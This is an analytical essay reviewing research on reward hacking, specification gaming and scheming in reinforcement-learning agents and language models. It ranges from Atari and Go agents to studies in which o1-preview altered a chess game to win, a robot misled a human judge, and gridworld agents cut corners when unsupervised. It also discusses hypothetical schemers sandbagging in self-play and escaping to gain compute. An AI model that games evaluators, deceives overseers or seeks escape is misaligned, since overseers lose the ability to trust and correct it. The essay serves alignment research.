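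The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run. The 87 per cent figure is also close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so the large gap came mainly from the model breaking promises less often when the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty. This still shows that the model's honesty depended on what it had read about the grader, but not why the model followed the grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seekers as one case in a wider class of AIs with similar motivations. For example, a model might care about passing tests but not about the reward that follows. We also cannot use the gap to tell a schemer from a model that likes approval.

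Højmark and colleagues report some direct evidence on representation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A monitor that reads internal activity detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

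### Why the method would not work on an Atari agent

The Q\*bert network took in screens and put out joystick moves. Researchers had no way to tell it that reward now came from somewhere else, and it had no concept of a grader to update with that information. They could have altered the game's points and continued training, but the agent would then have learned a new behaviour by trial and error, as it had learned the old one. The behaviour would eventually have changed whether it was a habit or a pursuit of reward, so the change would not have shown which it was.

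If researchers had searched the network's internal activity for a sign of training, they might have found only a difference between the screens in training games and test games. When the screens are alike, the activity they cause is alike too.

These agents received no information about their training, which rules out the experiment but is also the best reason to expect a negative result, since a policy cannot adapt its behaviour to training it has no information about. This argument is strong, but it isn't a measurement. It applies equally to games with good and bad scores. The gap between the score and the intended goal was enormous in Q\*bert and very small in Go, but agents in both games had no way to learn that a score was changing their weights.

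### Does reward become the goal?

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that an agent trained on reward usually won't want reward, and Højmark and colleagues cite him on this point. His argument concerned methods like the Pong rule, in which reward only determines which earlier computations the training strengthens.

Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Just before each press, the robot's network is detecting rubbish and steering towards the bin, so training strengthens those computations. Training would strengthen a plan to get the button pressed only if the robot already had such a plan and had acted on it. Learning about the button later would not automatically make the robot want to press it, just as learning how a drug affects the brain does not automatically make a person want the drug.

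Turner argues that selecting for high reward selects equally for whatever always accompanies it, so a policy that aims at reward need not get more of it than one that aims at something else. If binning rubbish is the only way to get the reward button pressed, a robot that cares about clean floors does as well as one that cares about the button. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but few people make that their main aim in life.

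This account fits the boat well, since trial and error is enough to explain its circling. It is less secure as a general rule, because a simple learning method can produce a policy that does track reward. If only the left of two levers gives reward, a network with no memory learns to pull it, and continues to do so after the researchers swap the rewards. A network that receives its recent rewards as inputs, and has trained through many swaps, can learn to change levers after a few failures, even with its weights frozen. Reward now guides its choices directly, but it is not a training-gamer, because it has no representation of the training process.

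Planning complicates the matter further. AlphaGo Zero's search chose moves partly by their estimated result, so one could equally well say that the program aimed at reward or at winning.

The strongest reason for doubt applies to language models. Turner had reasoned that an agent would develop other aims before it knew anything about reward. But a language model already has the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. Turner accepts this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to make reward a model's main goal. The o3 results fit his revised view, since they show growing sensitivity to the grader but not a model that would give up everything else for reward.

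The variety of training may also matter. A toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL* suggests that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when reinforcement learning is more diverse, even if it starts out rare. An agent that trains only on CoastRunners can rely on one habit, which every successful episode strengthens. If it trains on a hundred different games, each game's habit gets only about a hundredth of the practice, while a tendency to work out what scores points and then do it could help in all of them. A tendency to work out what the designers want and do that would get just as much practice, and would earn just as much reward wherever the score matched their wishes. Reward-seeking gains an advantage in the games where the two differ.

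## The same games with a judge or with access to the scorer

The Atari and Go agents had no judge to mislead and no information about being trained. Either fact could explain why they never tried to deceive anyone. Changing only the evaluator, while keeping the game and the kind of agent, could separate the two explanations. Researchers came close to doing this in 2017, when they replaced the scores of Atari games and simulated robots with human judgement.

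### From comparisons to a reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated-robot tasks and seven Atari games, using a person's judgments in place of the rewards that the environments compute. This person, whom the paper calls a "human overseer", watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and chose the better clip, called it a tie, or said they could not compare the two.

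People are too slow to score every action of an agent that needs hundreds of hours of experience. The researchers therefore trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict the person's choices. It assigns a number to each moment of play and adds the numbers up over a clip. If two clips have totals A and B, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

P = e^A / (e^A + e^B)

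With totals of 2 and 1, P is about 0.73. Training reduces the −log of the probability predicted for the person's choice. This is 0.31 if they chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second, so an unexpected choice changes the reward model more. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which keeps every prediction between 0.05 and 0.95.

The policy and the reward model learn at the same time. While the policy plays, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm reinforces behaviour that the reward model scores highly. The system picks new pairs of clips, favouring those for which several copies of the reward model give different predictions, and the person's answers update the reward model. The policy never interacts with the person directly, because its reward is the reward model's prediction of what the person would prefer.

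Each robot task took 700 comparisons and each Atari game took 5,500. Contractors answered a typical query in three to five seconds, so a task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. They saw less than 1 per cent of what the agent did.

On the robot tasks, this worked nearly as well as the usual formulas. The Atari results were mixed. In Enduro, a driving game, the agent did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the game's own score, because people tended to reward any progress towards overtaking another car. In Q\*bert, it never got past the first level, possibly because such short clips of that game are hard to judge. The method could also teach behaviour that no existing score measured, such as backflips, which the one-legged Hopper learned from about 900 comparisons.

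A longer version of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) includes the contractors' instructions, which told them to judge only what they saw in the clip. The researchers also removed the robots' penalty for effort, because nobody can see the forces at a joint in a video. The usual formula for the Hopper takes those forces from the simulator. A human judge has an idea of what the task is for, but has less information about what is happening than the simulator provides.

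### The hand that seemed to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object while a person judged it through a camera. The robot learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's angle. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

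A program that read the positions of the hand and the object from the simulator would not have made this mistake, though it might have made others. Adding a judge so created a way to earn reward by looking successful. Under the payoff test, this resembles the football forward's dive, since the trick worked only because of what the judge believed.

Trial and error is enough to explain the false grasp, without the policy having to represent a camera or a person. Suppose that in one clip the hand stops well short of the object, and in another it happens to stop between the object and the camera, so that it seems to be grasping the object. The person prefers the second clip, the reward model learns to score that position highly, and the policy moves the hand there more often. A real grasp would look about as good but needs much finer control, so the policy may well learn the false one first.

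OpenAI does not report any test of whether the robot had a model of the judge. It could have tested this by moving the camera and giving the policy its new position. A policy that had learned to block the viewer's line of sight might have moved the hand to match, while one with a fixed habit would have put the hand in the old place. Without such evidence, we can say only that the robot misled a judge.

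### Exploiting a learned reward model

A reward model can also go wrong after people stop giving feedback. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes a Pong agent whose human feedback stopped early in training. The agent later reached situations that no one had judged, and the reward model overestimated their value. As a result, the agent learned to hit the ball back and forth endlessly, which earns nothing under Pong's own score, instead of winning or losing the point.

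*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) examines such failures in nine games. The agents first imitated recordings of an expert player, then trained on a reward model that learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of clips. In most runs, a program replaced the human judge and picked whichever clip earned more points in the game. The agents beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games.

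The researchers then took the reward models from successful runs, froze them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The frozen model's predicted reward rose sharply while the real score plummeted.

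The exploitation did not last when comparisons continued during training. Once an exploit became common, clips of it were compared with clips of better play and lost, so the reward model learned to score it lower. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models, and concluded that keeping a human in the loop effectively prevents it in Atari games.

That conclusion depends on the judge. Most of the comparisons came from a program that read the game's points directly, so a misleading picture could not fool it. The frozen reward models appear to have learned from this program, in which case the agents exploited errors in the models rather than errors by the judge. More feedback corrects such errors if the judge can recognise bad behaviour. With the robot hand, more comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the mistake, so OpenAI had to change what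 the evaluators could see.

Human judges also had their own ideas about good play. Agents judged by people did clearly worse than those judged by the program in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Pong, people gave more weight to hitting the ball than to scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain more by missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. People also mislabelled between 5 and 10 per cent of the clips, which lowered performance in Montezuma's Revenge but had little effect in most games.

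A human judge might have stopped the CoastRunners boat from circling. In Pong, however, the original score already measured what players want, and using human judges instead created a gap between that goal and what the agent was rewarded for.

### A supervisor inside the game

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces a set of small games in which an agent moves around a grid. Each game has a reward that the agent trains on and a hidden performance score that measures what the designers want.

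In the "absent supervisor" game, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step. The short route crosses a tile that costs 30 points if a supervisor is present and nothing otherwise. The game decides at random, with equal chances, whether the supervisor is there in each episode, and the agent can see which it is. The performance score always deducts the 30 points. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the totals: the short route returns 47 without the penalty and 17 with it, while the long route takes nine steps and returns 41. On average, then, the possible policies compare as follows:

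| Policy | Reward | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the long route | 41 | 41 |
| Take the short route only when the supervisor is absent | 44 | 29 |
| Always take the short route | 32 | 17 |

An agent that checks for the supervisor gains 3 points of reward and loses 12 points of performance. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, using small networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. Both learned to take the short route when the supervisor was absent.

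Leike and colleagues compare the problem to the diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test. The agents' behaviour does change with a sign of supervision, as in the cue test, but this supervisor is only a marker on the grid and a line in the scoring code. If the designers had called the marker rain and said the tile was slippery when wet, the same training would have produced the same policy, and nobody would think it deceptive to take the shortcut on dry days.

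The supervisor also makes no judgement that could be mistaken, so it is not an overseer in the sense used here. The agents never saw the performance score, so they could not have learned that the designers minded. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem unfair. The experiment does show that an agent needs to understand very little to behave differently under supervision if training supplies both a visible cue and a reward for using it, though the ordinary Atari games supplied neither.

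Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models the same game as text. The prompts showed the grid and listed the available moves, but did not explain the goal or the penalty. All four models preferred the short route whether or not the supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28 points of reward and 13 of performance, close to the 32 and 17 of a policy that always takes the short route. This looks more like a failure to notice the supervisor than an attempt to exploit its absence, though Çağatan and Zhao count it as gaming.

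They also used reinforcement learning to train smaller models on the visible reward. The largest, with 14 billion weights, was scoring about 40 points on reward and 25 on performance when the researchers ended the run to save money. A policy that always took the short route would average 32 points of reward, so this model had probably begun to go round the tile when the supervisor was watching and cross it otherwise. If so, it was learning the same policy as the much smaller networks of 2017.

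### When actions can reach the scorer

Another gridworld lets the agent interfere with its evaluator. The agent has to water tomato plants, which dry out at random, and earns reward for every plant that looks watered. Stepping into a cell with a bucket makes all the plants look watered without watering any of them. Because the reward depends on what the agent observes, staying in that cell earns the maximum. A2C and Rainbow both learned to do this and neglected the plants.

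These agents used the same algorithms as those in the other gridworlds, and their networks were just as small. They needed no concept of a scorer, because they could raise the score by accident and then learn to repeat the action that raised it.

In early 2025, Palisade Research asked seven language models to beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Morris (2025) reports in *Sore loser* that the models played Black and entered their moves through a command line, which let them act on the computer running the game. Some altered the game instead of winning through play.

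According to TIME magazine, Palisade ran hundreds of trials with each model between 10 January and 13 February. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 per cent of its trials and succeeded in 6 per cent. DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11 per cent and never succeeded. None of the other five models tried without a hint from the researchers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried when given a hint, while OpenAI's newer o1 and o3-mini did not cheat at all.

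These rates are approximate. Companies change their models without announcing it. o1-preview cheated more often in early tests, which Palisade left out because the rate later fell. OpenAI may have strengthened the model's safeguards. Heavy demand on DeepSeek's service also meant that R1 had less time to think than o1-preview.

The rules of chess defined a win as exactly for these models as for AlphaZero. But AlphaZero could only choose among legal moves, whereas these models could also edit the record of the game, so an exact definition of a win could not ensure that they won by legal moves.

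The models Palisade tested also had almost no chance of winning honestly, whereas AlphaZero trained against an opponent of its own strength and could always gain by playing better. In one trial, o1-preview wrote that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly", which suggests that it had considered how the instruction differed from what its users probably meant. It wrote this on a scratchpad that the researchers could read, which a careful deceiver probably wouldn't do.

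The games did not change the models' weights either, so they offered no reward in the training sense. The cheating could be a habit from earlier training or a deliberate reading of the instruction, and the rates alone are not enough to tell which. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) considers the study a reasonable measure of specification gaming but is more cautious about generalizing its results. Models evidently can behave this way, and the review's main doubt about this line of research is whether they would do so under natural conditions.

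### Before and after reasoning training

Chess is only one task, and the seven models differed in many ways. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, ran a broader test in May 2026. They count a model as gaming a task when it does something that its developers or users did not intend but that the evaluation scores highly. Their eight settings have different weaknesses:

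- In two programming settings, one of the automatic tests expects a wrong answer, so only incorrect code can pass them all.
- In a data-entry setting, the instructions for one task are missing, but a loose automatic check accepts any invented answer in the right format.
- In a customer-service setting, the model is supposed to give every customer a link for rating its work, and can leave the link out when a customer is angry.
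- The other four involve a sales quota, an email recommending that the user replace the model, and two kinds of multiple-choice question.

The customer-service setting comes closest to having a judge the model can influence. The researchers measure how often the model withholds the rating link from hostile customers and subtract how often it does so with friendly ones. If those rates were 30 and 10 per cent, the gaming rate would be 20 percentage points. Withholding the link changes which customers' opinions are counted without changing the opinions themselves. To recognise the advantage, a model has to have learned something about how people give ratings.

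Every leading model tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

To study the effect of training, the researchers compared four pairs of models with public weights. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, mainly on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. The second model gamed more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32 to 170 per cent, so a rate of 10 per cent would rise to between 13 and 27 per cent. In the pair with the 32 per cent increase, the first model had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models. The increases in the other three pairs ranged from 56 to 170 per cent.

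On average, gaming rose by 301 per cent in the three settings that involve coding, but by only 43 per cent in the other five. Since the training relied heavily on programming problems, the models may have learned particular tricks from those problems and carried them over. They may also have learned a general style of reasoning that makes gaming more likely. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations because they had no access to the training runs.

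In some of the more complicated settings, the earlier model in a pair could not get far enough to game the evaluation. Part of the increase may therefore reflect greater ability rather than a greater tendency to exploit a gap.

More time to reason had a weak effect. All the models gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but the effect reversed in at least one setting for each model. Telling a model not to use the specific exploit, an instruction the CoastRunners boat had no way to receive, was more effective. It lowered the rate of gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low, and brought it close to zero in the sales setting.

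Çağatan and Zhao's experiments, published a month later, include a simplified version of CoastRunners from the 2017 gridworlds. The boat gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, so moving back and forth over one tile earns as much as sailing round the course. A2C and Rainbow had learned to go back and forth, and language models with 7 and 14 billion weights did the same after reinforcement learning. The language models got about 22 points of reward and a performance score near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps. Agents with very different amounts of knowledge therefore learned the same exploit.

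Two larger models played this game without any training on it. GPT-5-mini settled into the loop and continued even after writing in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Thinking sailed round the course, although nobody had told it that the aim was to complete laps. Knowledge about computers can lead a model to an exploit, but knowing what people usually want from a boat race can evidently lead it away from one.

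### What changed besides the evaluator

The experiments with small networks come closest to changing one thing at a time. But Christiano and colleagues also blacked out the score on the Atari screen and hid the ends of episodes from the agent, since either could have revealed the aim of the game. The gridworld experiments keep the algorithms fixed, but each gridworld is a different task.

In the chess study, far more changed at once. Unlike AlphaZero, o1-preview had access to the computer, understood English, knew how programs store a game, and had trained on many other problems. If AlphaZero had started with a keyboard instead of a list of legal moves, its random typing would almost never have changed the board in a useful way, so it might have trained for a very long time without discovering that it could reach the scorer. An o1-preview restricted to legal moves could not have cheated,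 however much it knew. Cheating at chess seems to require both access and ability, and the study does not show how much each contributes.

A cleaner experiment would give models of increasing ability the same access to the same game. Palisade roughly did this with seven models, but the results did not follow ability, since o1-preview cheated and the more powerful o1 did not. Differences in safeguards could explain this, in which case the models differed in their willingness to cheat as well as their ability to do it.

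## Does the lack of an exploitable evaluator explain the lack of scheming?

AlphaZero had no access to its scorer and no knowledge of computers, so comparing it with o1-preview cannot show which of the two kept it to legal moves. The claim about game-playing agents gives most of the credit to the evaluator. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Training strengthens trainer-modelling only if trainer-modelling raises reward. (A policy does trainer-modelling if it represents the people or programs that train it and uses this to choose its actions.)
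2. If the evaluator is exact, the environment is closed and no overseer judges the play, trainer-modelling cannot raise reward above what good play earns.
3. Go and chess programs trained under almost exactly these conditions.
4. So training never built trainer-modelling into them, and a program without it cannot scheme.

The lack of an exploitable evaluator is a good reason to think that training did not push these programs towards scheming. It is a weaker explanation of why they didn't scheme, because they knew so little that they probably could not have schemed under any evaluator.

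### Traits that spread without earning anything

As it stands, the argument starts from too strong a premise. A trait can spread because it accompanies high reward, even if it does nothing to bring the reward about. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this hitchhiking. They describe it with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology:

change in T = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

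Here s is the amount of the trait in one of the policy's outputs, T is the average of s over all outputs, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies an output's probability. The covariance is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to become more likely. The last term covers cases where the amount of the trait in the same output changes by Δs.

Suppose a program wins half its games, and a training step multiplies the probability of each game by a factor ω, which is 1.2 for wins and 0.8 for losses. A trait appears in 10 per cent of the games. If the program wins half of those, their average ω is 1 and the trait stays at 10 per cent. If it wins three quarters of them, the average is 0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 1.1, and the trait rises to 11 per cent. The trait rises by the same amount whether it caused the extra wins or merely accompanied them.

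Soubki and colleagues checked this on an artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended on an action's quality. The trait did not affect the reward but was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a user's hint, and they rewarded the model only for correct answers, not for agreeing with the user. When at least half the training hints were right, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test.

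A model of the trainers could in principle spread in the same way. If the first version of a Go network to find a strong opening also happened to have a crude model of its trainers, training would strengthen that model along with the opening. But the experiment with the artificial policy also showed that a trait cannot spread if no output displays it. A Go network starts with random weights and its only input is the stones on the board, so it has no model of its trainers for training to amplify.

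That limit is strict only for traits visible in the output. A network's model of its trainers is internal, and the network could start to compute something new while still choosing the same move. The last term of the equation allows for this, but it would happen by accident, and the network would have no information from which to build the model.

Trainer-modelling also takes capacity away from the task. A Go network could not use weights devoted to modelling its engineers to play Go. Carlsmith notes that a policy with goals beyond the episode risks wasting effort on consequences that training does not reward, which creates training pressure against those goals. For a similar reason, one commenter on *Physics of RL* wants to add a penalty for reasoning about reward to its mathematical model. The commenter argues that if such reasoning only works on top of ordinary skill at the task, a policy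 would do better to develop more of that skill.

Stated more carefully, the premise is that training strengthens an agent's modelling of its trainer only if some trace of that modelling already exists and tends to accompany higher reward. The Go programs seem to meet neither condition, so the argument still holds.

### Is good play really a ceiling?

In a closed environment with an exact evaluator, no policy can score higher than perfect play, but AlphaGo Zero was far from perfect for most of its training. Training compares a policy with slightly different versions of itself rather than with perfect play, so anything that helped AlphaGo Zero improve, including modelling its trainer, could have earned it more reward.

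*Physics of RL* describes two ways reasoning about reward could win out over ordinary habits when there is only one environment. It could lead to better actions from the start, which the post calls a skill gap. Or it could start out no better than those habits but improve faster with practice, overtaking them before they have mastered the task.

When a person tries an unfamiliar video game, asking what the designer would reward may be a good way to find out what earns points, and it may work better as the person learns more about designers. A language model might benefit similarly on an unfamiliar task.

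It is hard to see how knowing that engineers in London had chosen its scoring rules would help a Go network find a better move. Knowing how Go is scored does help a beginner, but that is knowledge of the game, and AlphaGo Zero's search already applied the scoring rules whenever a simulation reached the end of a game. This is not a proof, but it seems safe to assume that knowing about the people who set the rules gives no advantage in Go or chess. The assumption is less safe for a policy that already knows a lot about people and has to guess the rules of the game it is learning.

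### A schemer would win too

An exact evaluator removes the reward for trainer-modelling, but it also hides trainer-modelling from anyone who looks only at results. Suppose one trained network in a thousand is a schemer, and schemers win as often as other networks. If a network wins a hundred games, the chance that it is a schemer is still one in a thousand.

Defenders of the argument can reply that it is based on what training rewards, not on the results, so it could be right even if nobody could confirm it from the play. But this reply changes what the argument explains. The absence of scheming in Go is itself an inference, since no researcher has looked for scheming there and failed to find it.

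A schemer waits until it can safely act on its own goals, but a Go program would not get that chance in matches after training, because it can still only place stones, pass or resign. It could lose on purpose, which would look like weak play.

Carlsmith's usual schemer seeks high reward so that training will leave its goals alone. That strategy fails in self-play, where the average reward is zero however the network plays. AlphaGo Zero's weights change when the network predicts the result wrongly or when the search disagrees with its proposed moves. In theory, a network that understood this could play both sides so that every game ended as it had predicted, which would leave training with little to correct.

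Such a network would stop getting better at Go, so it would fail the 400-game match that each new AlphaGo Zero network had to win before it could generate training games. This kind of schemer would therefore be detectable, because it would give up playing strength to keep its weights. It would also have to understand its own training procedure in detail, and nobody has reported a network like that. But the idea shows that self-play can give a schemer a reason to play badly even when the game is scored perfectly.

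### Gaps were not enough

Atari games had many ways to score points without succeeding as intended, and agents exploited some of them. Yet nobody has reported an Atari agent that was training-gaming, so an exploitable evaluator is not enough to cause that behavior.

This does not make the argument invalid. The argument is that without a gap there will be no trainer-modelling, and that can be true even if there would be none with a gap either. But an explanation should identify something that makes a difference. A lamp with no bulb stays dark whether the switch is on or off, so the switch's position doesn't explain why the lamp is dark, even though turning the switch off would be enough to keep it dark.

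The Atari gaps may have been the wrong kind to produce scheming. The boat in CoastRunners scored by hitting targets in the water, so understanding OpenAI's researchers would not have raised its score. If so, we should look at gaps that a policy can exploit only by misleading somebody.

The robot hand that seemed to grasp an object exploited a gap of that kind, but trial and error was enough to find it. In the available evidence, adding a judge led to behaviour that misled the judge, but there was no sign that the agent had the understanding that scheming requires.

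### Ignorance as the simpler explanation

All forms of training-gaming require a policy to know that it is in training. An Atari agent received screen images and AlphaGo Zero received the positions of stones on a board, so not knowing they were in training would explain why neither gamed it, whether or not their scores could be exploited.

A defender of the evaluator argument might say that the policies' ignorance of training is part of that argument rather than a rival explanation. On this view, the policies didn't learn about training because that knowledge would not have increased their reward, and training only develops what increases reward.

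But reward can only strengthen knowledge that the policy can acquire. If DeepMind had offered AlphaGo Zero a huge reward for a move that depended on its lead engineer's name, the network could have learned the move by trial and error, but not the name, because no arrangement of stones contains it. Even a badly flawed evaluator would not have removed this limit, which came from the network's inputs.

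A closed environment limits what a policy can affect, but not necessarily what it knows about the world. A Go network could not affect anything outside the game and had no information about the outside world. A language model that answers arithmetic questions by choosing a letter may also be unable to affect anything except its score, but it has read about computers, companies and AI training.

An agent that doesn't know it is being trained could still acquire a goal that later leads it to scheme. Carlsmith describes a model that trains on collecting gold coins and acquires the goal of having as many gold coins as possible over all time. If it doesn't know that other episodes exist, it behaves the same way, and earns the same reward, as a model that wants coins only in the present episode. Later, once it understands its situation, it might work out that it should behave well until training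 ends. A game-playing agent could conceivably have acquired such a goal, but it could not have made that plan.

### The missing comparison

The known cases can be sorted by whether the policy was aware of being in training and whether it could exploit the evaluator.

| | Little or nothing to exploit | Exploitable evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy unaware of training** | AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: strong play, no known training-gaming | CoastRunners, Q\*bert and the robot hand: scoring exploits, no known training-gaming |
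| **Policy aware of training** | No clear case | Language models that learned to pass coding tasks by editing the tests: more sensitive to what a grader wants |

I placed the agents in the top row based on what they could observe, because nobody measured their awareness. Training runs like o3's probably belong at the bottom right, although they mix many tasks, which may be scored well or badly. I left the chess study with o1-preview out of the table because the models were not trained on those games.

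Training-gaming is absent from both boxes in the top row, even though the evaluator differs between them. In the right-hand column, behaviour aimed at the grader appears only in the bottom box, where the policy is aware. We would expect this pattern if ignorance were the whole explanation, but it is also compatible with the evaluator mattering a great deal once a policy is aware. We could learn whether it does only by comparing the two boxes in the bottom row.

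One recent experiment nearly fits the empty box. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the work of Højmark and colleagues during a course on AI safety. It used Olmo 3, an open language model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check. It did not find the growth in reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues had found in o3.

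This result fits the idea that checkable rewards do not produce reward-seekers, but it comes from a single course project and does not provide the missing comparison. A program that checks answers can still make mistakes, as when a programming test expects the wrong output. The project also had no matching version of Olmo trained on a more exploitable evaluator. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many other ways, including how much reinforcement learning they went through, so the evaluator may not have caused the different results.

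A proper test would train two copies of the same language model to write proofs for the same mathematical problems, with a program checking each proof. One copy's checker would accept only valid proofs, and the model couldn't tamper with it. The other copy's checker would accept certain faulty proofs. Researchers would then give both copies the contrasting documents about what graders and users want, and measure how far each followed the grader. If only the copy with the faulty checker had become more sensitive to the grader, the difference in checkers would be the cause. If both had, an exact score would offer less protection than the argument assumes.

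*Physics of RL* proposes related experiments with small language models in which researchers would set the advantage of reward-seeking and how often it occurs at the start. They would train the models on one environment at a time and then on several together. The post itself contains only mathematics and simulations.

The top and bottom rows of the table might differ in more than awareness. A commenter on the post objects that it conflates whether an agent plans ahead with whether it treats the grading process as something it can change. AlphaGo Zero planned many moves ahead but took the scoring as fixed, while the boat in CoastRunners probably did neither. The commenter thinks an agent that plans well could be dangerous even if it regards the scoring as fixed. For example, it could threaten a user into exercising because its reward depends on the user's heart rate.

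### What a game-winner could want outside the game

Byrnes expects both the Atari and chatbot traditions of writing rewards to lead eventually to scheming. Only one of his two arguments depends on an evaluator's faulty judgement.

According to the argument about judgement, training punishes getting caught more consistently than it punishes breaking the rules. Byrnes argues against hoping that an agent will learn the simpler lesson of always following the rules, because game-playing agents already learn rules with exceptions. For example, DeepMind's MuZero can learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad unless the ghost has turned blue.

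He also doubts that catching an agent in staged temptations would remove its desire to break rules. A prisoner who has suffered for several failed escapes learns which attempts don't work, but he will still leave if the guards are dead and the gate is open.

In Go, the lack of an exploitable evaluator fully explains the lack of scheming. The environment was closed and the evaluator was exact. The program offered AlphaGo Zero only legal moves, so the network could not break a rule and had no violation to hide.

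The other argument is that reinforcement learning tends to produce agents that score well, and almost any score is easier to raise with money, computing power and help. Byrnes therefore thinks that even an agent whose only goal was to win video games could benefit from an escaped copy of itself, a "friend on the outside" that could get it more computing power.

An exact evaluator does not prevent a program from stealing computing power to search more deeply, because the extra wins would be real under the rules of Go. KataGo, for example, lost a smaller share of its games to the cyclic attack when it ran far more simulations per move. The claim that modelling the trainer can't raise reward above good play holds only for a fixed amount of computation, and the closed environment, not the evaluator, keeps that amount fixed.

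Byrnes accepts that the argument is not conclusive. Training may not find a strategy that would raise reward, and reinforcement learning often produces a policy much worse than the best one. This limitation is especially relevant to escaping from a laboratory, because escape is difficult and an agent that gets halfway gets no reward.

Byrnes's remarks on the evolved tic-tac-toe program explain why such strategies did not worry the people who built early game-playing agents. The program's objective rewarded only winning. Byrnes thinks the result would be terrible if a capable agent had that objective in the real world. But the bots could not do any real harm, and they "don't even know that the real world exists". The programmers could also fix each exploit after they saw it. Byrnes calls this control, as opposed to giving an AI good intentions, and thinks it was the norm in reinforcement learning.

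On this view, the closed environment prevented scheming and the exact score contributed very little. But his remark combines two protections, since the bots could do little outside the game and also did not know about the world outside it. The tic-tac-toe case separates them. The networks' moves crashed their opponents, so they had effects beyond the board, but nothing like scheming followed because the networks had no idea what a computer was. I would give the ignorance of agents of that period at least as much credit as their closed environments. Preventing scheming in an agent that knows what a computer is would have to depend more on closing the environment.

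Readers of Byrnes's posts have raised several objections. One commenter points out that trainers reward what an agent did over a limited period, so training should favour seizing power only if doing so increases reward within that period. These periods are currently short. In a game of Go, a copy of the agent would have to escape, acquire computers and send help before the last stone is played.

Byrnes replies that the link between training periods and planning will not hold for the agents he has in mind, which would plan more like people. His ten-year-old has a thirty-year career plan. The example shows that long plans don't require a long history of rewards for such plans, but not that training on short games would produce them. The objection still seems right for agents like AlphaZero, whose plans consisted of moves on a board.

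In the same discussion, Byrnes's critic objects that he assumes a scheming AI with perfect abilities while treating any AI that helps to oversee it as flawed. The critic argues that helpers don't have to be perfect, as long as the agent cannot systematically exploit them. Byrnes answers that his claim is about what an agent would want to do if it were confident of getting away with it, not about whether it will ever have the chance. A small child who loves climbing, for example, may sincerely want to climb Everest even though it is very easy to stop him.

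That answer makes his thesis easier to defend but harder to test on games. If closure only prevents an agent from acting on a desire, then we can learn little about what game-playing agents would have wanted from decades of their harmless behavior. However, unlike a child who wants to climb Everest and has at least heard of mountains, the Go and Atari agents lacked the concepts needed to want to deceive an evaluator.

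A third commenter asks whether the pessimistic argument also applies to the rewards Byrnes hopes to find, which would depend on an agent's thoughts as well as its behaviour, since an agent might learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity just as it learns to fake good behaviour. Byrnes partly agrees, and says the argument does cover some of these rewards, such as a reward for curiosity.

### A correct reward does not fix the goal

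The evaluator argument also doesn't explain which goal a policy learns. Lauro Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for collecting the coin in CoinRun, a platform game, but the agent kept running to the right after they moved the coin. The agent could not touch the scoring code, and no person judged it. Its evaluator was as hard to exploit as Go's, but the agent still did not learn to pursue what the evaluator measured.

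The cause was the set of training levels, which always had the coin at the right-hand end. Running right therefore earned the same reward as going for the coin, so nothing in training favoured the intended behaviour. If the coin had been somewhere else in 5 of every 100 levels, an agent that only ran right would have missed up to five coins, and training would have had an error to correct. Even an exact evaluator can only score situations that come up.

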